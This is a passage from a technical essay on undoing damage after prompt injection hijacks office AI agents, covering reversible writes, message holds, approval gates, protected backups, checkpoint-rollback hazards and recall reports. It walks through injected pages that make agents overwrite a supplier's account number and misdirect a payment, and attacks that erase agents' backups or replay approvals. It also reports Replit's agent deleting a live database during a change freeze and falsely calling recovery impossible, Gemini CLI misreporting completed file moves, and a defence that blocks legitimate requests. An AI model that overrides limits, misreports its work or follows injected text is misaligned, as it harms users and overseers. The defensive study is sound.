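Other limits are institutional, because a bank, hotel or email provider has to agree to the reversal. These limits depend more on contracts and prices than on software. Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that hotels and airlines often charge less for bookings that customers can't cancel. An agent told to find the cheapest room may therefore choose a nonrefundable one. The company could avoid this by paying for a flexible rate, so the objection is partly right here too.

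It is much weaker when the limit is informational, meaning that someone has learned something. Neither a backup nor a contract can make a recipient forget a password, although a contract might discourage them from using it. Counting reversible actions also hides how much harm the irreversible ones can do. If an agent makes a hundred bookings that the company can cancel and sends one email containing a customer's medical records, the email will probably do more harm than all the bookings.

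Even a reversible action can usually be undone only for a limited time. If an injected prompt makes an agent book a hotel room with free cancellation until the day before arrival, an operator who discovers the attack after that may have to pay for the whole stay.

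## Preparing writes in advance so that they can be reversed

To make W5 reversible, the system must save the supplier's old account number before the assistant overwrites it. Many other repairs depend on something the system saved or delayed before anyone suspected an attack. Four measures cover most of what an office assistant does.

| Measure | Where it would help | What the operator can do later | Main cost |
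|---|---|---|---|
| Save the prior value | W5, supplier record | Write the old number back | Storage, and a second copy of any confidential data |
| Mark records as deleted instead of erasing them | Any record an injected instruction makes the agent delete | Remove the mark | Every program has to respect the mark |
| Stage changes on a branch | W6, shared document | Discard the branch before colleagues read it | Somebody has to review and merge each change |
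| Hold outgoing messages | W7, email | Delete the email before it leaves | Held messages arrive late |

A saved value has to be complete and current. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm that it has saved the old state before the tool runs. If it can't, the call counts as no more reversible than it would be without a copy. In their browser tests, one web form saved a draft only after the first edit, so only that edit came back unless the browser itself recovered the final text. A nightly backup can be out of date in the same way, so the system should save the account number immediately before each change.

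Deletion marks work for databases, and files need something similar. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair cloud services. When one of these agents tries to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead.

A branch is a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version until somebody merges it. If the assistant had put its paragraph for W6 on a branch, the colleague would have kept editing a clean document. But a reviewer who doesn't know the supplier's real account number might well approve the merge.

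### Holding a message until it is safe to send

Restoring a saved copy of the data cannot unsend an email. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a paper on agents that share a data store, gives the example of a tool that sends an email and then records the confirmation. Cancelling the database change removes the confirmation, but the recipient still has the email.

Engineers who design systems to survive crashes call this the output-commit problem. After a crash, such a system returns to an earlier saved state, which may undo some of its recent work. It can roll back all its own programs together, but it can't recover banknotes that a cash machine has already dispensed. The system therefore releases an output only when it will never have to roll back the state that produced it. It usually ensures this by first saving that state, or a log from which to rebuild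 it.

When guarding against a crash, a system can hold output very briefly, because saved work is safe. A contaminated source, however, can be discovered weeks later, no matter how much work the system has saved. Holding an agent's email therefore only reduces the risk of sending one that came from a bad state.

Suppose the assistant writes W7 at 10:00 and the mail system holds it until 11:00. If a security firm reports the supplier's page at 10:40, the forward search finds W7 in the outbox and the operator deletes it. This reverses the write completely, because no outsider has seen it. The hold achieves nothing if the report arrives at 11:10, or if the first sign of trouble is the supplier's call about the missing €4,200 more than two days later.

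The cost falls on every held message, and almost all of them are harmless. Let q be the share of messages that are contaminated, F(h) the chance that somebody discovers the problem within h hours, L the loss if a contaminated message gets out, and c the cost of delaying one message by an hour. A hold is worthwhile on average when

q × F(h) × L > c × h.

Suppose F(1) is 20% and L is €4,200. If one message in 10,000 is contaminated, a one-hour hold is worth about 8 cents per message, which is less than the cost of keeping most people waiting. If one in 100 messages with bank details is contaminated, the same hold is worth €8.40 for each of them. The company should therefore hold messages with bank details and send room confirmations immediately. It would have to estimate q and F(h) from its own incidents.

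A hold also stalls any task that needs a reply. An agent that books a hotel can't add the booking reference to a calendar until the hotel receives the request. The log should list a held message as queued, so that other agents don't assume the recipient has it.

### Checking the whole task before release

A check at the moment of release can stop W7 even if nobody has noticed the attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent makes its local changes in shadow state, a temporary version separate from the real files, while its messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. When the task is ready to finish, Cordon checks everything together. Its rule is

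commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon lets a task commit only if the task is valid under the current constraints, its external effects are still pending, and its local writes and deletions are recoverable. The constraints are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. If the task fails the check, Cordon discards the local changes and blocks the pending messages.

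In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, and the leak can be seen only by following the data from the logs to the message. For W7, the company could add a policy that bank details from a web page may not leave until a person has verified them.

Cordon stopped the violation before release in all 45 risky workflows that the researchers tried, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped it in 14. The workflows suited Cordon because the researchers were looking for violations that spread over several steps. They also report that tasks took 25% to 28% less time with Cordon than with ordinary execution, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval, which is probably the main drawback of a hold.

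A new task also starts a new transaction. If W5 passed the check at the end of the assistant's task, the second agent's payment two days later would need its own check, which would depend on the source label stored with the account number.

### GoEx and STRATUS

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people judge the results afterwards. Its system relies on undo when an action can be reversed and on damage confinement when it can't.

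For a call to an online service, GoEx looks up the matching undo command in a table. If there is none, it has a language model write one and records whether it worked, so that the model should make each mistake only once. A single mistake could still do damage, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those commands. Whether one command reverses another also depends on the arguments. For example, a command to delete a Slack message might not simply reverse sending it, because it could remove several messages.

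GoEx offers two ways to undo database changes. It can leave the transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it, which gives a reliable undo but may make other users wait. It can also make the change at once and keep a model-written command to reverse it. Others can then continue working, but the command may be wrong. GoEx first tests the command on a small imitation of the database, which a model also writes. For files, GoEx uses Git to restore earlier versions, but only within the chosen folder.

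Damage confinement limits what the agent can reach. GoEx searches the user's request for the name of a service and provides only that service's login details, so a request to send a Slack message would not give the agent access to a bank. This would help against an injected page that demands a payment, but not against W7 if the user had asked the assistant to send email. Patil and colleagues describe GoEx's design but don't measure how often its undo commands work.

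STRATUS is stricter and blocks any action that has no undo. Before each change, it saves the affected object's state on a stack. If a repair goes wrong, an undo agent restores the saved states, newest first. This part of the system follows fixed steps, without using a model to decide what to do.

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair, which can have at most 20 commands, by measuring the cloud system's health before and after:

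μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a higher score is worse. In one example, a repair with a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes it and the score returns to 15. A successful upgrade may also raise the score temporarily, from 15 to 22, before reducing it to 11. STRATUS keeps the upgrade because only the final score counts.

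STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues guarantee that a repair never leaves the system in worse health than before, but only if every undo is exact and no other agent is changing the system. They acknowledge that some application data and outside interactions are still difficult to undo exactly.

STRATUS would have kept W5, because an office has many simultaneous writers and a false account number triggers no health alert. The stack would still hold the old number, so a later recall could restore it. But undoing everything in the stack would also cancel the room booking, so the operator should apply only the entries that the provenance graph marks.

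### Searching for an inverse before allowing a call

An office assistant can't refuse every action that lacks an exact undo, because sending email is part of its job. POLAR, from Kang and colleagues, accepts reversals that don't restore everything. Before a call that would change something, it searches a set of hand-written rules for a sequence of actions that could reverse the call, and checks some of their conditions against the current database. For example, a rule might list cancelling a flight as compensation for booking it. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence, or if the sequence it finds scores below 0.80.

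A step that compensates for an action scores

w × (1 − loss),

where w is the rule author's confidence in the rule and "loss" is the share of value that the reversal can't recover. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the call goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, it is 0.72 and POLAR blocks the call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward, a measure of how well the agent completed its tasks, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. The model that scored highest without POLAR scored lower with it for all three companies. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which can be legitimate requests.

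Even the gains may have little to do with the search. In one test, the researchers removed every rule that applied to the airline's tools, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. That difference is well within the margin of error, so simply refusing more actions could explain the improvement.

Reversibility is also a poor guide to whether an action is right. If POLAR had a rule for restoring the saved account number, it could allow W5 even though the new number is false. It would block W8, but it would also block every legitimate payment that has no acceptable inverse.

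### What an approval gate would have paused

A company can instead require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested rules for this on 2,158 recorded agent runs, 1,209 of them benign and 949 with injected instructions. They counted the points where each rule would have paused the agent.

Once the agent has read any data, their session-aware gate pauses every later call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. This includes opening a web page, because the address can carry data to the site's owner. The attack had succeeded in 47 of the injected runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a specific action.

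| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware gate, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate covered 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and added only nine pauses in benign runs. It covered all 11 because it treats web pages as a way for data to leave. That precaution is sensible, but the gate's advantage could be smaller where attackers use other routes.

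The 29 out of 29 result doesn't show that the gate prevented 29 harms, because nobody saw an approval request during these runs and a person might have approved some of the attacks. An agent might also have tried another route after a refusal, but the logged runs continued without one. The count leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to a single action, and it doesn't measure how much damage any attack would have done. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

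The increase in pauses is small, but the total is large. The gate would have required at least one approval in 651 (85%) of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded. Someone who approves harmless requests all day could easily approve W7 too.

Saving the old state can reduce the number of approval requests, but mostly for the wrong actions. Waghmare and Sufi also tried waiving approval for additions to private files when the system had saved the earlier version. This removed 15 pauses, 14 of them in injected runs. All 15 files were recoverable in the simulation, but somebody would have to notice the attack before restoring them. Until then, other agents could read the altered files.

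### Keeping logs and backups out of the agent's reach

An injected instruction can make an agent delete its backups as well as change its files. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, only a protected backup survived such an attack, although a backup under the agent's own user account worked just as well after ordinary damage. Protected backups also restored the exact original files in eight other attacks on agents' memory, instructions and settings.

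Making a backup read-only may not be enough to protect it. In the same study, the agent couldn't edit a read-only memory file that belonged to the system administrator, but it could delete or replace the file because it controlled the folder. Stronger operating-system controls blocked all six methods of changing the file that the researchers tried. These controls also blocked a legitimate update, which makes them awkward for live memory but not for a backup, since the agent never needs to change it. The log does need new entries, so the host should add them through an account the agent can't use.

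Every restore in the main test also erased one legitimate update, because the researchers had made exactly one after each backup. To estimate what a real restore might lose, they counted the memory, instruction and settings items that agents changed in 236 ordinary sessions. Agents changed an average of 0.15 items per coding session and 2.09 per system operations session. Restoring an operations agent to the start of a session would therefore lose about two updated items, and going back several sessions would probably lose more.

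A signature on a backup doesn't show that the backup is the latest version. *ElephantAgent* tested this on a case in which a company had approved an outside service to review its code, then withdrawn permission for confidential work. The attacker restored the agent's old memory, in which the approval was still valid. MemLineage, which signs each memory entry, let the agent send confidential code to the outside service in all ten trials, because the old entries had genuine signatures. ElephantAgent stopped all ten attempts. It keeps the fingerprint of the latest approved state on separate, protected servers, so an attacker who rolls back the agent's computer can't roll back the fingerprint too.

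ElephantAgent's ten successful recoveries from a prompt injection also discarded some work. Each session had five recorded steps, and the injected text entered at step 3. Every recovery returned to step 2, which removed the injection along with any sound updates in steps 3 to 5. The user can redo those updates only if they know what they were, which is another reason to copy the history before a rollback.

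The system saved a snapshot after every step, so no clean step before the injection was lost. In the coding tests, the snapshots took up to about 1.3 MB per task. ElephantAgent as a whole, including its checks and record-keeping, made those tasks take 2% to 7% longer, after adjusting for variation in the model's speed. More frequent snapshots couldn't have saved the work in steps 4 and 5. How much of that work is lost depends on how soon somebody notices the attack and whether the operator can replay the later steps without the injected text.

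## New faults that a rollback can introduce

Rolling an agent back removes the injected text from its state, but can also remove its record of what it has done. If the operator restores the second agent to a point before it paid the €4,200 invoice (W8), the agent will see the invoice as unpaid and may pay it again.

### What a checkpoint restores

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' checkpoints into three kinds by what they restore. The narrowest kind restores only the state of the agent framework, the software that runs the agent. This state includes the conversation, progress through the task and intermediate results. LangGraph and CrewAI work this way. When a LangGraph user returns to a checkpoint, every later step runs again. LangChain's *Use time travel*, part of LangGraph's documentation, warns that this includes model calls and requests to other services,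 which may return different results.

Workspace checkpoints save the files an agent is working on. Claude Code, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. It can't undo file changes made by shell commands, and it usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes a restore that brings back the files and conversation and then proposes the original tool call again, so the user could easily approve the same action twice.

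The broadest kind of snapshot saves a whole virtual machine. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated machines, saves a machine's files and memory, including running programs, and can start new machines from exactly that state.

None of these restores outside systems. Google's agent framework, ADK, leaves that to the developer, according to its documentation page *Rewind sessions for agents*. ADK's rewind also skips anything the agent stores for a user or a whole application instead of a single session. If the assistant had saved W2 at either of those levels, the false account number would survive the rewind.

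### Five failures after a correct restore

A checkpoint can restore everything it saved and still leave the agent in a situation that never existed before. Wu and colleagues describe five ways this happens:

- **Missing internal state.** An agent checks a settings file and notes that it is valid, but the file is in a temporary folder outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the note comes back and the system rebuilds the folder from a template. The agent then uses a file that nobody has checked.
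- **Mutually inconsistent state.** An agent corrects a file, tests it and records that it passed. The restore brings back the record from after the test and the file from before the correction.
- **A changed outside world.** An agent saves a list of current employees, and one of them then leaves the company. The restored agent sends internal documents to everyone on the old list.
- **Replay that takes another path.** An agent runs a random selection of tests before releasing some software. One test finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the restore, it runs a different selection, misses the defect and releases the software.
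- **Forgotten external effects.** An agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before recording it. The restored agent asks for another, and the first key stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

To measure how often these failures occur, Wu and colleagues used 347 task traces from two benchmarks on each of five systems, for 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery command, then checked for each failure.

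| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Mutually inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Changed outside world | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Replay that takes another path | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
| Forgotten external effects | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

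E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves files and memory together. Hermes and Cline save workspaces, which can leave the files and the conversation at different points in time. The percentages measure hazards more than actual harm, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the task's outcome.

The 2.3% figure is probably far too low for an office assistant. Most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, so few agents took external actions that a rollback could make them forget. An assistant that sends emails and payments all day would have many more chances to repeat one.

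An attacker can also exploit these failures. In three demonstrations, a restored agent released malicious code as verified, forwarded mail from a real mailbox without permission, and paid an invoice twice on one approval.

Recovery can go wrong whether the system records an action before or after taking it. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed an outside resource, and forced a failure between the action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the record came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened.

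### Paying the €4,200 invoice again

Suppose a manager approves the invoice at 9:50, the host saves the second agent's state at 9:55, and the agent pays at 10:00. Days later, the operator restores the 9:55 checkpoint. The agent has an approved invoice and no record of paying it, so it sends another €4,200. LangGraph repeats the approval request only if the approval step comes after the checkpoint, so the second payment would go through without a new approval.

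Where the money goes depends on what the company has repaired in the meantime.

| When the agent resumes | Second payment by the agent | Total paid out | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier record is still false | To the attacker | €8,400 | Nothing |
| The record is correct | To the supplier | €8,400 | €4,200 |
| The record is correct, and the accounts team has already paid the supplier | To the supplier | €12,600 | €8,400 |

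In the second case, the supplier gets the right amount only by luck. Nobody decided to make that payment, and if the accounts team doesn't know about it, they may also pay the supplier.

### Why the bank may not recognise the repeat

A bank can recognise a resent request by its reference number, called an idempotency key. An ordinary program can save the whole request and resend it unchanged, but a restored agent writes the request again. If the model also makes up a new key, the bank treats the request as a new payment.

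Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier state could make it repeat a payment. They used Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected duplicate reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also tested single-use approvals. When the server checked only the approval's signature, the agent could reuse an approval after a restore in both trials. A server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

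Models are much better at reusing a key they can still see. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied agents that retried after an error without any rollback. In one group of tests, every service accepted keys and the original request was still being processed when the agent retried. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Agents changed the key only twice, and both times the action happened twice. Key changes can be more common after a crash. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, cite a study in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 crash recoveries.

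The host should therefore create the key and store it where the restore can't reach it. It also needs a reliable way to decide which requests count as the same action, and computing the key from the request's contents is too crude. Trofimov and Novikov examined 30 harmful recoveries in which agents had rewritten code after it failed partway through. Content-based keys would have matched every harmful write in only 14 to 18 of them. In 30 episodes across all the confirmed partial failures, the same keys would also have matched writes that the task required.

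For a payment, the invoice number is a better basis for the key. Two genuine invoices for €4,200 from the same supplier then get different keys, while a second attempt to pay one invoice gets the same key even if the model words the request differently.

### Reusing the result or starting a branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with that record. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and recipient.

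If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the tool. If it means something different, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier action and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch. If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published its design, so their trials show that the fault exists but do not test the remedy. They acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes and that an attacker might deceive it.

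When the restored agent tries to pay the invoice after a recall, ACRFence should return the recorded result of W8, which shows that the payment went through. That prevents a second payment, but it also wrongly indicates to the agent that the supplier has its money. The comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the payment order doesn't contain the account number. The operator has to mark W8 in the record as paid to the wrong account, then authorise the replacement payment as a new action with its own key.

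A rollback can let an agent use the same approval twice. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of a school that approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint to consider another. To prevent a second purchase, the system has to know that both branches depend on the same approval. A complete list of past calls isn't enough to show this. The paper proves that two records with identical calls and approvals can require opposite decisions if the links between the calls and approvals differ. Those links therefore have to be in a record that the agent can't change.

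### A safe order for the restore

The failures above suggest an order in which to restore an agent:

1. **Stop the agents.** Otherwise one could make another payment after the operator has copied the record. ADK also advises against rewinding an active session, because it doesn't save the state and the log in a single transaction.
2. **Preserve the record of effects.** Copy every outside action, key, approval and bank reference to storage that the restore won't overwrite. Include requests that never received a reply.
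3. **Restore the checkpoint.** Bring the files and conversation back to the same point.
4. **Recheck approvals and the outside world.** Compare what the agent now expects with the preserved record and with the current state of the bank, the supplier record and the mailboxes.
5. **Resume.** Return recorded results for actions that have already happened, and require fresh approval for anything new.

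Step 2 has to come before step 3 because the restore could erase the only evidence of a payment. Step 4 has to come after step 3 because the restore brings back old approvals and assumptions, which an earlier check would miss.

The exact point chosen in step 3 also affects whether the agent can safely continue. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) examined all 317,296 points at which 5,540 agent logs could be cut. About 11% of the cuts fell between a request to the model and its result, so the agent could not safely continue from there. Another 38% were usable only if the system returned the model's recorded answer instead of asking the model again.

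Restoring an agent's context and working environment together avoids some inconsistencies. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this in one operation and keeps information from earlier attempts for the agent to use. In a recall, that information could include the injected text, so the operator should check it before the agent resumes.

Step 4 is hardest when the agent stopped while waiting for a reply. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, never treats a timeout or a dead process as evidence that an action didn't happen. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, distinguishes a request that was never sent from one that had no effect. It also requires operators to allow for late effects before they issue new approvals or start compensation.

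Checking the bank's records too early can be misleading. If the company sent a payment request at time t₀, the bank finishes or drops requests within Δ, and its records lag by up to λ, the operator can rely on the records only after

t₀ + Δ + λ.

If the processing limit is 10 minutes and the lag is 3 minutes, an operator should wait 13 minutes after the request. Li proves that without a known limit, checking cannot both guarantee that the task gets done and rule out a duplicate, unless the service supports keys. Before resending a payment that has no key, the operator should ask the bank to confirm that it has cancelled the first request.

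Approvals need a similar check. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires the system to query the service provider and the authorisation records after any restart before it acts on an old permit. In the invoice example, the manager's 9:50 approval has already been used, but the agent's restored state shows it as unused.

A good final result is weak evidence that all this worked. In tests of *Nexus* (2026), another system for running agents, researchers stopped an agent just after an outside service had completed an action but before the agent recorded it. All 24 runs eventually gave the right output, but two of the four recovery settings produced six duplicate effects each. In Li's tests, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. The operator should therefore compare the bank's list of payments with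 the preserved record.

Restoring an agent may not remove the cause of a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These were mostly ordinary errors, but restoring state is also not enough if the supplier's page is still poisoned when the assistant resumes.

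For W8, the company can avoid most of these risks by not restoring the second agent, because that agent never read the page. The operator can correct the supplier record, withdraw any note the agent saved about the payment, and handle the refund and replacement payment by hand.

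## What a recall report should say

After the repairs, people at the company still have to decide whether to follow up with the bank, trust the supplier record and switch the assistant back on. Few of them will read the logs, so they will rely on the recall report, which lists what the recall reversed, offset or left in place, and what it could not determine. They may give up on data or money they could have recovered if the report wrongly lists it as lost, and they will go on using anything it wrongly lists as repaired. Coding agents made both mistakes in July 2025, in two incidents that involved no attacker.

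### Two agents that misjudged the damage

Replit's agent builds software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing it when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on his posts, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide described a rollback that included database changes. It also doubted that this was really a production database, because the project looked like a quickly built test, so Lemkin might have coped with the loss. A company with real customers in the database could have believed the agent and spent weeks rebuilding data it could have restored.

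A false report of permanent loss can also lead to real permanent loss if the owner believes it until the backups expire. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each production database, by default for seven days, and the owner can restore the database to any point in that window. If an owner accepts on day 2 that the data is gone and doesn't question this until day 9, the history from before the deletion will have expired.

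The other agent was Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to move some files into a new folder. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the folder reportedly failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. Because the folder didn't exist, each move renamed a file to the folder's intended name and overwrote the previous file.

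The agent did check its work. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's blog post about both incidents, describes how the agent listed the old folder, saw no files there and declared that stage complete. But the old folder would be empty whether the files had moved or vanished. Listing the new folder would have revealed the problem.

Once Gupta reported the files missing, the agent changed its account. In its final message, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* from a Mashable report, it wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and called the loss irreversible. It may have been right about most of the files, since attempts to revert the moves failed. But it was guessing at the cause, and the quoted message omits the file that survived. Whether anything else was recoverable depended partly on whether Gemini CLI's project snapshots, which are off by default, had been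 turned on.

If the report lists the €4,200 from the misdirected payment (W8) as gone, nobody may call the bank while the money is still in the attacker's account. If it lists the money as refunded just because somebody submitted a claim, nobody will follow up on the claim.

### Why a success message is not a check

A tool's success message can mislead an operator even when the tool works as designed. Anthropic's guide to file checkpointing describes a command that rewinds files to a chosen point from outside a Claude Code session. When the command succeeds, it prints a line confirming the rewind. But it doesn't undo most changes made by shell commands, so a poisoned file could still be in place after the message appears.

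Claude Code does warn about some gaps. It won't restore files that are links to a file stored elsewhere, and after a restore it shows how many files it skipped. To learn which ones, the user has to turn on debug logging beforehand. A recall report needs the names, since "skipped 2 files" could mean two icons or the template for every supplier payment. Snapshots also expire, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one, and a rewind after that can fail with a message that it restored nothing. Tabnine, another coding assistant, deletes old checkpoints when a new session starts. It creates none in the mode that runs tools without asking for approval, where the user is least likely to notice a bad change.

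A failure message can be just as misleading. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, a sender can request that a message be deleted from recipients' mailboxes. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that the administrator's message log lists the request as "Failed" whether or not it worked, because the system discards the request in both cases. The actual result is in the details of the discard event, so an operator who read only the status column would report every successful deletion as a failure.

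An operator should therefore count a repair as verified only after reading the affected item in a way that would reveal a failed repair. For the supplier record (W5), that means looking up the account number the way the payment software does and comparing it with the number the supplier confirmed by phone. The checking tool also has to make its own failures visible. Replit's database history viewer does this by showing an error when it can't load the old data, instead of showing the current data, which the operator could mistake for the old.

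The report also has to define what "restored" covers. For their Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi listed what they compared, such as file contents and markers of an unfinished merge, and what they left out, such as Git's internal record of past positions. Without such a list, "rolled back to Tuesday's checkpoint" can mean several things. According to Replit's July 2025 guide, a rollback included database changes. According to a later version of the documentation, it left the database alone unless the user selected it. The current page on data recovery includes the development database but excludes the production one. The report should name each file and database that the operator restored.

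### Telling people who saw the old version

A repair can confuse people who remember what was there before. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addresses this problem for email. It describes a system that lets an administrator rewind a mail server to an earlier state, repair it and replay the users' later actions. A user might then find that a message they had already read has changed or disappeared.

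Brown and Patterson's email system records what it showed each user, usually as a short fingerprint, and compares this with what the user would see after the repair. If nobody saw the old version, it keeps the change without notifying anyone. If somebody did, it usually puts a message in that person's mailbox that apologises and explains what changed and why. They expected users to accept this because mail filters were already replacing suspected viruses with explanations.

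The same rule works for a recall. The company should notify reader r about write w when

seen(r, w) and before(w) ≠ after(w),

which means that r saw the contaminated version and the repair changed it. If three colleagues opened the weekly summary (W4) before the operator rebuilt it, those three need a notice. Without an access log, the operator has to assume that everyone who could open the summary did. Some differences don't matter, and Brown and Patterson's system ignores changes in the order of messages. A colleague likewise needs no notice that the four true facts in W4 now appear in a different order.

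People may also have acted on the old version. In Brown and Patterson's example, a user deletes an email because of its contents, and a repair then changes those contents. Their system would typically cancel the deletion, inform the user and let the user decide again. In a recall, cancelling a person's action automatically could be a mistake, because the person may have had other reasons for it. If a colleague postponed an order after reading the false paragraph in the shared document (W6), the report should let the colleague decide again whether to postpone it.

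The timing of failure notices also matters. When one mail server can't deliver a message, it immediately notifies the sender that delivery has failed for now and that it will keep trying, typically for four hours. It sends a final failure notice only after that period. From then on it never delivers the message, even if a repair makes delivery possible, because the sender may already have done something else. If a recall report lists an unfinished repair as failed, someone might, for instance, pay a supplier again while the bank is still reversing the first payment.

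### Recalled emails and the duty to notify

Outlook, Microsoft's email program, already gives the sender of a recalled message a report that lists each recipient's status as recalled, pending or failed. The status is often pending at first, and the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours. The report for the email in W7 should also list a separate status for each recipient, because the company might reach one of the two outsiders and not the other.

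For years, this feature worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced an extension to other organisations from August 2026. It is off by default, and the recipient's organisation has to add the sender's to a list of trusted organisations. The company could therefore recall W7 from a recipient's mailbox only if that recipient's employer uses Exchange Online and allows recalls from the company. The recall might succeed with one recipient even if the other's employer doesn't allow it. Recalls can also fail for other reasons, and Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* gives Microsoft's figures for the success rate, which was 40% before a redesign in 2023 and about 90% after it.

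W7 could have done harm even if its status were "recalled". By default, the system also deletes messages that the recipient has already read, and an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025) notes that the report doesn't show when a message was read. Copies that a recipient forwarded by hand remain. The system also doesn't notify recipients of the deletion unless an administrator has turned on notices. A recipient who had already copied the false account number into a supplier list would keep the number but lose the email that showed where it came from. The company therefore still has to phone both recipients.

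When an organisation corrects or erases personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the organisation must also tell them who the recipients are. A bank account number is personal data if it belongs to an identifiable individual, such as a supplier who is a sole trader, but usually not if it belongs to a large company. The recall report should therefore record every recipient and when the company contacted them, even if no lawyer has yet decided whether Article 19 applies.

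### One status for each write

A status records what happened when somebody tried to undo a tool call, whereas a reversibility class predicts what undoing it would take. The eight statuses proposed below extend Outlook's three to cover the other outcomes of a recall.

| Status | When to use it | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed and verified | The false content is gone, the sound content remains, and a separate check confirms both | The check, its result and the time |
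| Reversed but unverified | The repair ran, but nobody has checked it or the check missed some copies | The tool's output and a list of what to check |
| Compensated | A further action has offset the harm, though the original write still happened | A receipt or confirmation, and any remaining loss |
| Pending | A person or outside system has not finished | The reference number, the person responsible and the next date to check |
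| Failed | An attempted repair did not work, but another route may exist | The error and the next option |
| Irreversible | No available action can undo the write | The options that somebody ruled out, and any correction sent |
| Kept after review | Somebody examined the write and decided to leave it | The reason and the reviewer's name |
| Unknown | The evidence doesn't show whether the write was derived, or what state it is in | What is missing, and any hold in place |

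A recall report should give as much evidence for "irreversible" as for "reversed and verified". If the Replit agent had been required to list the recovery options it had ruled out, its mistake would have been obvious, because rollback was in the product's own guide. If the company's bank refuses, the claim for W8 should be "failed", not "irreversible", until the company has also tried the recipient's bank and its own insurer.

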